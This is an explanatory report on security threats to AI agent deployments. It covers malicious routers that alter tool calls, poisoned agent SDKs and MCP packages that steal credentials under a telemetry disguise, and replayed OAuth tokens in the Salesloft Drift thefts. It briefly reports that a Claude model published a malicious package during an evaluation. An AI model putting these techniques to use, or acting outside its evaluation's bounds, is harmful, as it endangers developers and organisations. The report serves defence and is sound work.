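# Security threats to AI agent deployments: compromised runtimes, tampered SDKs and replayed credentials

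## What an AI agent runs on and what it must trust

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and surrounding software carries them out. The model produces only text. Ordinary code running on ordinary computers turns that text into actions, such as editing a file, installing a library or making a payment, and presents keys and passwords to other services on behalf of a person or company. An attacker who gains control of the code, the computer or the keys gains the agent's powers without having to manipulate the model.

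Attacks of this sort are much older than language models. They matter for agents because people now let agents run commands on people's own machines and log in to their accounts. Coding agents are the clearest case. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions on Anthropic's public API, and a coding agent normally works on a developer's computer with access to the developer's files.

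### One action, from request to result

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a user's request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. When the user types the request, it exists only on their machine. Malicious software with enough control of the operating system can read the request or change it before it reaches the agent, and the agent has no second copy to compare it with.

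The request goes first to the control program, which developers often call the harness. The harness assembles the prompt, the full text that the model receives. Codex combines general instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a description of its permissions, the current working folder and, finally, the user's sentence. Some of this comes from a settings file in the user's home folder. That file can also set the web address to which Codex sends its requests, and it determines the credential sent with them. Any program able to write to the file could therefore rewrite the agent's standing instructions or divert its traffic, and the model would still receive a well-formed prompt.

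Some of the tools on the list may come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. An MCP server might give access to a calendar or a company database. It receives the details of every call made to it and writes the result that the model reads, and it can change its list of tools during a conversation. Codex runs commands from its own shell tool in a sandbox that limits which files and networks they can reach. Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which must enforce their own limits.

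Codex is a finished product, but a company that builds its own agent usually starts from a software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code for calling the model, describing tools and running the loop. Developers install the SDK from a public package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and it brings in other packages. Agent frameworks depend on dozens of them, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), and an attacker can get in by taking over a maintainer's account or by registering a name one typo away from that of a popular package. Code from any of these packages generally has the same access to files, memory and keys as the agent itself. It may even run before the agent starts, since common package managers let a package run code while it installs, as Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in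 *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface*. A malicious package produces no error if its advertised functions still work.

The prompt then leaves the machine and goes to the model's provider, either directly or through a router, a service that forwards requests to one or more providers and returns their replies. Companies use routers to keep keys and bills in one place and to switch between models without rewriting anything. Encryption does not protect the exchange from the router itself. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that a router ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a separate one to the provider, so it can read the whole exchange, including any passwords in it. The agent cannot tell whether the reply it gets is the provider's or a substitute.

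That reply has two parts. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, write it as

r = ⟨r_txt, r_act⟩

where r_txt is the explanation that a person might read and r_act is the tool call, a structured instruction for the agent's software to execute. In Bolin's example the tool call is a shell command that prints the existing README. The control program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, and this repeats until the model returns a plain message instead of a tool call. A dishonest router operator can alter r_act and leave r_txt alone. In an instruction to install a library, one changed letter in the name brings in a different library, and the explanation beside it still reads perfectly well. The altered command also runs with the developer's own authority, as Xie and colleagues observe,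 because that is how coding agents run everything.

Suppose the user now wants to publish the finished diagram on the company's code-hosting service. The service requires a credential, usually an access token, which is a previously issued string of characters that represents a set of permissions. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The agent's software may also keep a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Any component that can read the agent's token storage, or the traffic that carries the tokens, can copy them. The original token still works after it is copied, so the agent carries on as before. A request made with the copy also carries a valid token, so the service has no basis for rejecting it unless it also checks where the request came from or requires proof that the sender holds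 a matching private key.

An agent can do little to check any of this for itself, because its checks run on the machine in question, and a hostile operating system can supply the expected answers. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, and one source is remote attestation, in which a chip computes and signs a fingerprint of the software a machine has loaded, and a distant party compares it with the fingerprint it expects. A provenance attestation is a signed record of where and how a software package was built, but it doesn't show what has happened to the machine where the package now runs. Neither guarantees that the software will behave well. Xie and colleagues note that attestation establishes which code is running, not whether the code is benign. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes much the same point about the short-lived certificates that companies issue to running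 programs, because these identify the process but don't guarantee what it will do next.

### Three things an attacker can control

It is useful to sort the attacks by what the attacker has hold of.

An attacker who compromises a device or runtime controls the environment in which the agent runs. The runtime consists of the control program, its libraries, the operating system and the hardware. Examples of compromise include malware on a developer's laptop and a rooted or jailbroken phone. On such a phone, someone, possibly the owner, has removed operating-system restrictions, which lets some software read or alter other software.

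An attacker can alter agent software without touching the victim's machine, by changing the code in a registry or a maintainer's account before the victim installs it. Once installed, an altered SDK is part of the runtime, so this attack differs from a runtime compromise in where it enters, not in its final effect. The entry point still matters because it affects who can find the problem. A registry can withdraw a bad package for everyone at once, but it holds no trace of a compromised laptop. Routers don't fit neatly into this division, but are probably best regarded as part of the agent's software that runs on someone else's computer.

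In a credential replay attack, the attacker uses a stolen copy of a key or token from their own machine and has no foothold in the deployment.

Compromised machines and altered packages tend to lead to stolen credentials. In November 2026, somebody published two altered releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package with a credential stealer that ran whenever Python started (Read, 2026, *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*). The stealer targeted tokens for Microsoft's cloud and for automated build systems, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*. Tokens are useful to attackers because they work from anywhere and can outlast a foothold on the machine, which ends when somebody cleans it. Deleting the bad package does not cancel a stolen token. The owner has to notice the theft and revoke the token at the service that issued it.

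### The model may have done nothing wrong

Most public discussion of agent security concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the agent will read, and the model follows them. The attack doesn't alter the model or the systems it runs on. Jiang and colleagues' whole analysis assumes an attacker of this kind, who does not tamper with the model's weights, standing instructions or hosting infrastructure and acts only through the documents and tools that the agent picks up as it works.

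The attacks covered here can succeed even when the model answers correctly. Fu and colleagues describe this for routers, where the provider's model may return a good answer but the action that reaches the user's files may not be the one in that answer. The same holds for a tampered library or a rooted phone. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, makes a similar distinction when counting attacks. If one malicious add-on carries both text that works only if the model obeys it and a program that runs regardless, the review counts two attacks because they have different causes.

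An attacker can combine prompt injection with an attack on the software around the model. A hostile web page may persuade an agent to install a malicious package, which can then do harm without the model's involvement. The two kinds of attack still need different defences. Developers have become rather good at hardening models against hostile text. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs. In it, 72 injection scenarios, each run ten times, produced no successful attack on three recent Claude models working with an automated check on their actions. That is an impressive result for prompt injection, but it has little bearing on a router that rewrites the answer after the model has finished, or on a stolen token, which an attacker can use without involving a model.

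An automated check on each command might still stop a crude substitution, because it can recognise a dangerous command whoever wrote it. Its value depends on where the check runs. A hostile control program can skip it, and if the request for a verdict travels through the same malicious router, the router's operator can change the verdict too.

### What agents add to old attacks

Software thieves stole tokens and poisoned packages well before anyone built an agent. Three features of agents make the same theft more damaging.

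An agent needs access to many services to be useful, so its owner gathers the credentials for them in one place. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that this makes agents attractive targets. In its hypothetical example, a company's procurement agent has wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool that the agent uses, inherits all of that access, and approves payments under the agent's name, so the logs look normal. Sharing keys between agents makes the problem worse, because a service cannot tell from the key alone which agent acted, or whether any of them did. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry figure that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, while only 21.9% treat each agent as having a separate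 identity.

Another is the time agents spend unwatched, although the evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic found that the median stretch of work by its coding agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. By August the company was recommending its newer models for tasks that run for hours, and describing a customer whose research agents work overnight. A thief needs a few seconds to copy a token, so even the median stretch is long enough. Long sessions matter more for tampering, because each further command gives the attacker another opportunity and nobody is there to see an odd result.

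Many agents can ask a person to approve each command, but people tire of answering. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that they were still watching. According to Anthropic, users accept 97% of the permission prompts they see, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips the permission checks.

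To test how well manual approval works, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated classifier, which Anthropic has since made the default on most of its plans, blocked 89% of the same commands. The exact gap is somewhat uncertain, because Anthropic was testing its own product and people in a paid study have less to lose than people working on their own code. Still, it seems safe to conclude that habitual clicking is a weak safeguard.

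The experiment changed only the words on the screen, and the dangerous command never ran. A hostile control program could do the reverse, displaying a harmless command and running a harmful one, and even an attentive reviewer would approve it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners hold that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems", and that organisations should protect agents within their existing security frameworks rather than treat agent security as a separate discipline. Those frameworks include least privilege, strong identity management, layered defences and monitoring. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* likewise compares poisoned agent packages to the SolarWinds and XZ Utils attacks, in which intruders hid malicious code in widely used non-AI software.

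This view is largely right about how the attacks work. A credential stealer in an agent SDK works as it would in any other software. The view is less convincing as a claim that existing practice is enough, and the agencies do not quite claim that, since they add that autonomy and complexity "can amplify conventional cyber risks". The best argument that it is not enough comes from Jiang and colleagues. Conventional supply-chain security relies on a list of components that somebody can inspect before deployment, but an agent may choose a tool or install a package partway through a job, so the list is never complete. Monitoring is also harder because it works by spotting departures from normal behaviour, and an agent may act differently on two identical requests with no attacker present. These are reasons to apply existing practices more strictly, and to expect some of them to work less well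 for agents than for other software.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Knowledge of these attacks comes from several kinds of work, each useful for different questions. An incident report shows that an attack happened outside a laboratory and sometimes what the attacker was after. It cannot show how common attacks are, because undetected thefts go unreported. Early reports are also often incomplete. For example, when Read described the Microsoft case on the day it happened, the root cause was still unconfirmed.

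Field measurements count only what the researchers could observe. Fu and colleagues criticize an earlier survey of 428 routers for this limitation, because it identified dishonest routers but did not track what agents did with the altered replies. Truong-Le and colleagues catalogue 284 distinct attacks from published research, and caution that their frequencies reflect what researchers have written about rather than what happens in the world. They also found 660 pairings of an attack with a proposed safeguard in the literature, of which 382 had not been tested directly.

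A laboratory demonstration proves that an attack is possible under conditions the experimenters chose, but not that real attackers could or would create those conditions. Protocol analysis can show whether a standard's written rules for issuing and checking tokens permit replay, but products do not always follow the standard.

Formal models give the strongest conclusions, but with the most conditions. A proof covers every attack within its model but none outside it. Xie and colleagues, for instance, give security arguments for a router that its own operator cannot read or alter, assuming that the hardware maker's signing keys are sound and that nobody extracts secrets by physically measuring the chip. They also built the router and found that it added about six milliseconds to each request. A working prototype shows whether a defence is practical to run, but not whether the proof's assumptions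 hold on the machines people rent.

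## Incident reports: altered software packages for building agents

In three public cases between September 2025 and November 2026, software for building or extending agents stole from the people who installed it while still working as advertised. Attackers published false releases of Microsoft's agent-framework and LiteLLM, two genuine, widely used packages. The thief behind postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, was its own publisher. This difference matters for defence because most of the usual remedies aim to stop outsiders from publishing under someone else's name.

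### Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026

Agent-framework is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents in Python. At 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026, a fake version 1.26.1 appeared on PyPI, five days after the genuine 1.26.0. A fake version 1.26.2 followed 33 minutes later.

The package for Microsoft's Python agent framework is little more than a list of other packages for the installer to fetch, and the attacker did not change that list. Markovic (2026), in *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*, notes that both false releases still fetched Microsoft's genuine core code, so agents built on the framework worked as usual.

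The attacker added a small startup file. Python reads such files each time it starts, mainly to find installed code, but it also executes certain lines in them. The stealer therefore ran even on machines where no program used agent-framework. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* lists everyday triggers, such as starting a test suite or opening a code editor that runs Python in the background.

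Several details helped the stealer escape notice. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) reports that it immediately split off into a background process, so builds and tests showed no delay. Its file names, comments and the label on its outgoing traffic imitated telemetry, the usage and error data that many products send to their makers. An engineer who spotted an unfamiliar outgoing request would have found it labelled as runtime diagnostics, which SDKs commonly send.

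The stealer copied environment variables, the named settings in which programs often keep keys and passwords, and picked out those whose names suggested a secret. It did the same for up to 300 other running programs, and it copied dozens of files in which common developer tools store credentials. One of the words it searched for was AGENT, which probably refers to the build machines in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, rather than to AI agents. According to KBY Technologies, the security company Endor Labs judged that automated build systems were the main target. These systems install packages constantly and often hold the keys for releasing a company's software, so they are more valuable targets than most laptops.

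The stealer also tried to obtain new credentials. A machine in Microsoft's cloud can have a managed identity, so that its owner does not have to store a password on it. Software on the machine, including malicious code, can request a token from a local address, and the cloud issues one because the request comes from that machine. The stealer requested tokens for twelve kinds of Microsoft resource, including file storage, AI services and the vault where customers keep other secrets. It made similar requests on Azure DevOps, and the second release added GitHub Actions, another widely used build service.

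Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Markovic that a build system able to request new tokens "is itself a credential", so victims need to do more than replace the stored passwords and keys. However, no one has confirmed that the requests succeeded. The security company StepSecurity cautioned that the code only attempted them, and KBY Technologies reports that another company, JFrog, found that the request to Azure DevOps was malformed and would have failed. The build job's existing access token could still have leaked, because many jobs keep it in an environment variable.

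#### How many people it reached

The false releases were available for about 45 minutes in total, by the timings in Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*. The package has around 190,000 downloads a month, or roughly 4.5 a minute, which would mean about 200 in 45 minutes, some of them for older, clean versions. Most accounts of the attack mention the monthly figure, which gives little idea of the harm. SafeDep noted that nobody yet knew the actual number of installs.

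The attacker collected the stolen data in a free inbox on a public website for inspecting web requests, and the inbox captured at most 50 submissions. These may have come from fewer than 50 victims, because the data-stealing code ran each time Python started and could report repeatedly from one machine. Researchers testing the package could also have contributed some. But the code didn't retry failed submissions, so data from some machines may never have arrived. The owners of those machines can't tell whether it did, and have to treat their keys as stolen. A single submission from a busy build server could also be worth more than the other 49 combined.

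In May 2026, a poisoned extension for a popular code editor was available for only about 18 minutes, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. GitHub's security chief said it was the root cause of an intrusion in which attackers copied about 3,800 of the company's internal code repositories.

#### The unexplained cause

On the day of the attack, Read found no release 1.26.1 in Microsoft's public source repository and no malicious code on its main branch. Microsoft normally publishes the framework and its core package together under the same version number, but the false release appeared alone. This suggests that someone built the package outside Microsoft's release process and uploaded it directly to PyPI.

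The next day, SafeDep reported that PyPI listed a second maintainer for agent-framework, besides Microsoft, and that this account had joined PyPI on the day of the attack. The account could also publish to five related packages. The date makes it an obvious suspect, but PyPI does not publish who uploads a file, and neither PyPI nor Microsoft had released the log that would show this. No one has explained how a new account got maintainer rights on an official Microsoft package.

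Microsoft told *The Register*, a technology news site, that it had "made some repositories private while we investigate malicious content". *The Register* suggested that the likely cause was a hijacked administrator account on GitHub, but nobody else has confirmed this. On 22 November, KBY Technologies observed that Microsoft had still not explained the break-in. By 1 December, Microsoft's advice was to rebuild affected environments and renew any credentials the stealer might have reached, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026). Rebuilding is safer than removing the package because Python's usual uninstall command starts Python, which runs the stealer again.

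The cause of an earlier attack on Microsoft is clearer. In May 2026, someone uploaded three fake releases of durabletask, another official Microsoft package, to PyPI within 35 minutes. StepSecurity reports that the attacker had the project's real publishing credentials and bypassed its build process. The two attacks look broadly similar, but SafeDep found no shared code or infrastructure.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

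LiteLLM is a library that gives developers a single interface for calling models from many providers, and much agent software depends on it. Companies also run it as their own router, but flaws in those installations are separate from the attack described here.

Attackers first compromised Trivy, an open-source scanner that searches code for known security flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its automated build process, where a scanner can read the secrets available to the build job. PyPI's *Incident Report* attributes the attack to an API token exposed through Trivy. On 24 March 2026, the attackers used stolen publishing rights to upload two false LiteLLM releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's own release process.

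The malicious LiteLLM releases contained malware that searched for cloud keys, database passwords and SSH keys, and sent them to a web address made to resemble LiteLLM's. PyPI warns that this kind of theft can lead to more thefts, because the affected developers may hold publishing tokens for other packages. PyPI attributes malicious releases of telnyx, a library for telephone and messaging services, to the same exposure.

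LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes the attack chain with less certainty than PyPI does. It says the company believes the compromise came from Trivy, and elsewhere that a maintainer's PyPI account may have been compromised. These descriptions are compatible, since a PyPI token acts on behalf of an account. PyPI also worked directly with the maintainers after the attack, so its firmer version is probably more reliable.

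#### What 119,000 downloads means

PyPI's figures for this case are the best available for any of the attacks. The false releases stayed up for 2 hours 32 minutes, or 152 minutes, and PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of them. That comes to about 780 a minute. In a normal week LiteLLM has 15 to 20 million downloads across all its versions, which PyPI averages to about 1,700 a minute. If downloads ran at the normal rate during the attack, the share that fetched a false release was

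780 / 1,700 ≈ 0.46

or a little under half. PyPI gives a range of 40 to 50%, and takes this as the share of installs that were unpinned, meaning that the installer was free to choose the newest version.

The calculation is a reasonable rough guide, but the average includes nights and weekends. The attack happened on a Tuesday during the European working day, when developers probably install more than usual. A higher normal rate would mean a lower share of unpinned installs.

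The figure of 119,000 counts downloads, and the number of victims may be lower or higher. Many build systems start each job on an empty machine and download every package again, so one company can account for hundreds of downloads in an afternoon. Mirrors of the registry and malware scanners also download new releases automatically. Downloads can also undercount installations, because a company may download a package once into an internal store and install it from there on many machines.

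PyPI says the malware ran on install, but according to LiteLLM, version 1.82.7 had malicious code in the component that acts as a router, and 1.82.8 added a startup file of the kind later used against agent-framework. A developer who installed 1.82.7 but never loaded the router component may therefore not have run the stealer. PyPI does not divide its total between the two versions.

*Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) describes a malicious package that one of Anthropic's Claude models published to PyPI during a cybersecurity evaluation. Fifteen real systems ran it within an hour. One was a security company's malware scanner, so the owner of a machine that runs malicious code may not be a victim in the usual sense.

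#### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM says the false releases were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 152. The shorter figure is hard to believe because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, nearly twice the normal rate for all versions of LiteLLM combined. PyPI runs the registry and has the records, so its figure deserves more weight.

The discrepancy matters to anyone checking old build logs. LiteLLM gives the upload time as 10:39 UTC, which on PyPI's timing puts the removal at about 13:11. LiteLLM tells users to check anything they installed up to 16:00, which is late enough to cover the removal. But the user-contributed scripts on the same page for searching build records stop at 12:44 by default. A company that changed only the date in them would miss the last 27 minutes before the removal.

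### postmark-mcp, September 2025

Postmark sends email for businesses, such as receipts and password resets. The postmark-mcp package on npm let an agent send mail through it. The package's publisher had no connection with Postmark, but had copied the company's public code and used the same name. The first fifteen versions worked as users expected. On 17 September 2025 the publisher released a sixteenth with one added line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address the publisher controlled.

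The agent's behaviour would not have revealed the hidden copy. The model chose the right tool and filled in the right details, and the agent received the usual confirmation. The email reached its recipient, who could not see the copy. The thief did not need to steal a credential because the package already had the user's key to the Postmark account and received each message from the agent to send. Changing the key would not have helped users who gave the new key to the same package.

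Koi Security, the company that exposed the theft on 25 September, reported about 1,500 downloads a week, and npm's counter stood at 1,643 in total when the package disappeared. These are recorded numbers, though they cover the harmless versions as well and include automated downloads. Koi's estimate of the stolen mail is another matter. It supposed that 20% of the weekly downloads represented active users, which gives 300 organisations, and that each sent between 10 and 50 emails a day:

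300 × 10 = 3,000 emails a day

300 × 50 = 15,000 emails a day

Koi's total is an estimate, because Koi did not observe what share of downloads represented active users (it used 20%) or how many emails each organisation sent. If the share were 2%, the total would be 300 to 1,500 emails a day. The estimate shows how much a small package could collect, but the real total could be confirmed only from the thief's mailbox.

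The theft continued after the package was taken off npm. Copies already installed kept working, with the hidden recipient still in place, until their owners removed them.

### How the usual remedies would have fared

After the LiteLLM attack, PyPI recommended several protections. Some are for people who install packages and others for people who publish them.

#### Lock files

A lock file records the exact version of every package an application uses and a checksum, or short fingerprint, of each package file. The installer rejects any file that does not match its checksum. PyPI points out that a list of version numbers alone is weaker because it lacks checksums.

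LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made bundle for running it as a router, pinned its package versions, and the company reports that customers who ran the image were unaffected. A lock file made before 17 November would likewise have kept out the false agent-framework releases. A lock file has to cover every package, because an application can depend on LiteLLM through another package without its developer knowing. LiteLLM warned users of agent frameworks and MCP servers about these indirect dependencies.

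After the agent-framework attack, Aikido advised users to pin the package to version 1.26.0. But SafeDep found that 1.26.0 accepts newer releases of four companion packages, and that on 18 November the suspicious maintainer account could still publish to all four. None of them had a new release at the time, but if one had appeared, a fresh install of 1.26.0 would have fetched it.

Lock files also have to change eventually, and many teams let software propose the changes. Tadros (2026), a software trainer, says in the short account *Microsoft Agent Framework Was Taken Offline* that automated update tools began proposing the false agent-framework versions within six minutes. Projects commonly test each proposed update automatically by installing it on a build server, so the stealer could run there before anyone had a chance to review and reject the update.

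A lock file would have pinned the malicious version of postmark-mcp for anyone who first installed the package after 17 September. An agent that installs a package partway through a job may also never use the project's lock file.

#### A three-day delay

PyPI also suggests setting the installer to ignore releases less than three days old, which gives people time to discover a malicious release and the registry time to remove it.

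| Package | Time from upload to first detection or report | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| agent-framework | 3 minutes (Endor Labs) or 22 minutes (SafeDep) | About 45 minutes, both releases together |
| LiteLLM | 1 hour 19 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| telnyx | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| postmark-mcp | About 8 days | About 8 days |

A three-day delay would have kept out the false releases of agent-framework, LiteLLM and telnyx with plenty of time to spare. It would probably have failed against postmark-mcp, because the malicious version passed the three-day mark on 20 September, five days before Koi's report. A two-week delay would have worked, but it would have meant always running older software.

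The three-day delay should still work if most people adopt it, provided that scanners recognise the attack. Security companies found the false agent-framework releases by scanning new uploads, which they do whether or not anyone installs them. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* says that its scanner caught each release within three minutes. Universal delay would be a greater problem where detection relies on early victims, because there might be none to raise the alarm. This applies to some extent to LiteLLM, where PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users. An attacker could also write code that stays inactive for the first three days, but scanners could examine it in the registry throughout that time.

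Delaying new releases also delays security fixes. PyPI therefore recommends pairing the delay with a tool that watches for these fixes, and two common update tools already exempt security updates from the delay. The setting is needed on build servers as well as laptops, because the agent-framework stealer targeted build servers. Editor extensions and npm packages need their own delays, since a delay on Python packages doesn't cover them.

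#### Short-lived publishing tokens

An ordinary PyPI publishing token lasts a long time, so a thief can use it weeks after stealing it. A project that uses PyPI's Trusted Publishers scheme doesn't store such a token. For each release, its build service proves its identity to PyPI and receives a token that soon expires. LiteLLM and telnyx both adopted the scheme after the attacks.

Short-lived tokens would have made the route through Trivy harder, because the compromised scanner would have found no long-lived token to steal. This helps only if the scanner runs outside the job that publishes releases, since code inside that job could request a short-lived token and use it immediately. LiteLLM's rebuilt release process separates scanning and publishing into isolated environments. PyPI also recommends that a person approve each release, which would stop an upload that relies on the build service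 alone.

The scheme would probably have prevented the durabletask attack too, since it began with a stolen token. It is unclear whether the scheme would have helped with agent-framework, because the cause of that incident is still unknown. If the new maintainer account made the uploads, Microsoft would have needed to control who had permission to publish as well as its tokens. The scheme would not have helped against postmark-mcp, because the attacker was the rightful holder of the publishing credentials.

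#### Provenance attestation

PyPI can attach a provenance attestation (a signed build record) to releases that come through Trusted Publishers. A release uploaded directly with a stolen token will lack the usual attestation, and a careful user can notice this.

This works only if the genuine releases have attestations, and agent-framework's did not. SafeDep checked version 1.26.0, the last clean release, and found none. Users had no cryptographic way to distinguish Microsoft's uploads from the attacker's, only weaker signs. The two false releases contained just an installable file, whereas every genuine release since 1.20.0 had also included a source code archive. Neither false release matched one in Microsoft's repository. A program could check for such differences, but few people would do so by hand before a routine update.

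After it was attacked, LiteLLM carried out a manual version of the same check, comparing releases 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with their source code, and found that they matched. The malicious code in the next two versions had never been in the public source, so a consistent record of earlier builds would have made those versions stand out. Even then, an attestation protects only users whose software rejects releases without one. PyPI claims only that an unusual release is likely to attract scrutiny.

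An attestation for postmark-mcp could have truthfully shown that the package came from the publisher's own code, which contained the malicious line. Its only possible benefit is that a user who read it might have noticed that the code did not come from Postmark.

### What the reports leave out

The exposure times in the table should not be used to estimate how long malicious packages usually survive, because they cover only attacks that were caught. The speed of discovery also depended partly on which methods scanners could already detect. The second LiteLLM release used a Python startup file in March, and agent-framework's attacker used the same method in November, when security companies already had good reason to look for it. An attack that used an unfamiliar method, or a single plausible line of code like the one in postmark-mcp, could go undetected for much longer.

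Most of the victims are also hard to identify. A registry's download counts don't show which downloads led to a theft, and the inbox in the agent-framework case belonged to the attacker. A company that finds an intruder using one of its keys may be unable to trace the theft to a package that a build server installed for one afternoon months earlier. In the 2025 Salesloft Drift thefts, by contrast, investigators started with stolen tokens that were already in use.

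Much of the evidence also comes from companies that sell protection against these attacks. Aikido follows its list of affected users with instructions for finding the false releases with its own product. Endor Labs and SafeDep each report how quickly their own scanners reacted, and nobody has compared them independently. This matters less for the technical details, because several competing companies examined the same agent-framework files and had good reason to point out each other's mistakes. They described the same startup file, the same disguise and much the same list of targets. Claims about scale need more caution, because large numbers make better advertising and outsiders can seldom check them. The only estimate of how much mail postmark-mcp stole comes from Koi, which sells tools for vetting such software.

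## Incident reports: stolen agent credentials used by attackers

In August 2025, an attacker used tokens issued to Drift, an AI chat agent made by the sales-software company Salesloft, to copy customer records from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The companies used Drift to talk to website visitors and had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer details and support requests. This is probably the best-documented theft of agent credentials, because Salesloft, Google's investigators and some of the victims all published their own reports.

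### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift connected to Salesforce through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act in a customer's account on another service without knowing the password. An administrator logs in to Salesforce once and approves the connection. Salesforce then issues Drift tokens that let it use the account without another login. Drift kept its customers' tokens in its own Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment.

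According to security notices on Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs, then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. Salesloft hired Mandiant, a Google-owned investigations firm, which found that the intruder had also used GitHub access tokens to search for secrets and had copied environment variables. Nobody has publicly explained how the intruder first got into GitHub. The Hacker News (2025) reported in September that this was unknown, and Salesloft's summary of the finished investigation does not cover it.

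#### Inside one customer's account

Cloudflare (2025), a network services company that used Drift on its website, published a timeline accurate to the second. At 22:14 UTC on 12 August, the attacker used the stolen credential to log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account and, one second later, requested a list of all its record types. Over the next two days, the attacker counted accounts and users, studied how support staff handled cases, and looked up Salesforce's limits on automated requests. Cloudflare believes the attacker wanted to stay within those limits to avoid detection.

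The main theft happened on 17 August. The attacker logged in from a new address and started a bulk export, a standard Salesforce feature for moving large amounts of data. Copying the text of Cloudflare's support cases took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. The attacker deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs.

Salesforce had little reason to refuse the requests, since each carried a valid token and was for data that the token's permissions covered. Two-factor login did not help, because the token takes the place of a login.

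The requests did come from different addresses than Drift's own. Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), lists 20 addresses that the attacker used, 18 of them belonging to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. One of the attacker's programs identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". Salesloft told its partners in September that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of addresses. Checking against that set would have stopped the requests that Google and Cloudflare recorded, but it might not have stopped requests sent from inside Drift's own AWS environment, which the attacker had already entered.

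#### What the attacker was looking for

Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attacker's main aim was to collect more credentials. After exporting the data, the attacker searched it for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are a good place to look because customers sometimes paste logs or keys into them. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It saw no suspicious use of them, and it replaced them.

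There is little evidence that the attacker got far with these further credentials. In late August, Google's investigators told the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop that they had not seen any of them used (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). However, Cloudflare logged one failed attempt on 9 August, three days before the attacker first logged in to its Salesforce account. The attacker tested a Cloudflare API token with a tool for finding secrets, but the token was invalid. Cloudflare could not tell where the token came from, though the source may have been another Drift customer's data.

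#### Where the figure of 700 comes from

Most accounts of the case say it affected more than 700 organisations. The figure comes from Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, who told CyberScoop that Google was "aware of over 700 potentially impacted organizations". He did not say how Google had counted them, and the figure does not appear in Google's advisory. It could be the number of organisations where investigators saw the attacker's requests, or the number whose tokens the attacker could have used. The two numbers might be very different, since Larsen's colleague Tyler McLellan said a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

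Other counts are much lower. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". By early September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to The Hacker News, about 3% of 700. Companies have reasons not to disclose a breach, so 22 is a minimum and a poor estimate of the total. Cloudflare wrote of "hundreds" of organisations, which supports the general scale but may rest on the same information from Google. It seems safest to treat 700 as the number of organisations that had reason to investigate, and the number of actual thefts as unknown.

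#### How the access ended

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Google said the attacks stopped at that point. This was too late for some victims, including Cloudflare, where the attacker had finished three days earlier. Cloudflare did not learn that it was affected until 23 August.

Salesloft at first told customers they were unaffected if they did not connect Drift to Salesforce. But on 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, almost three weeks after their first known misuse. The software company Elastic had received no notice that it was affected, but it checked anyway and found one exposed email account. Its Salesforce data was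 untouched.

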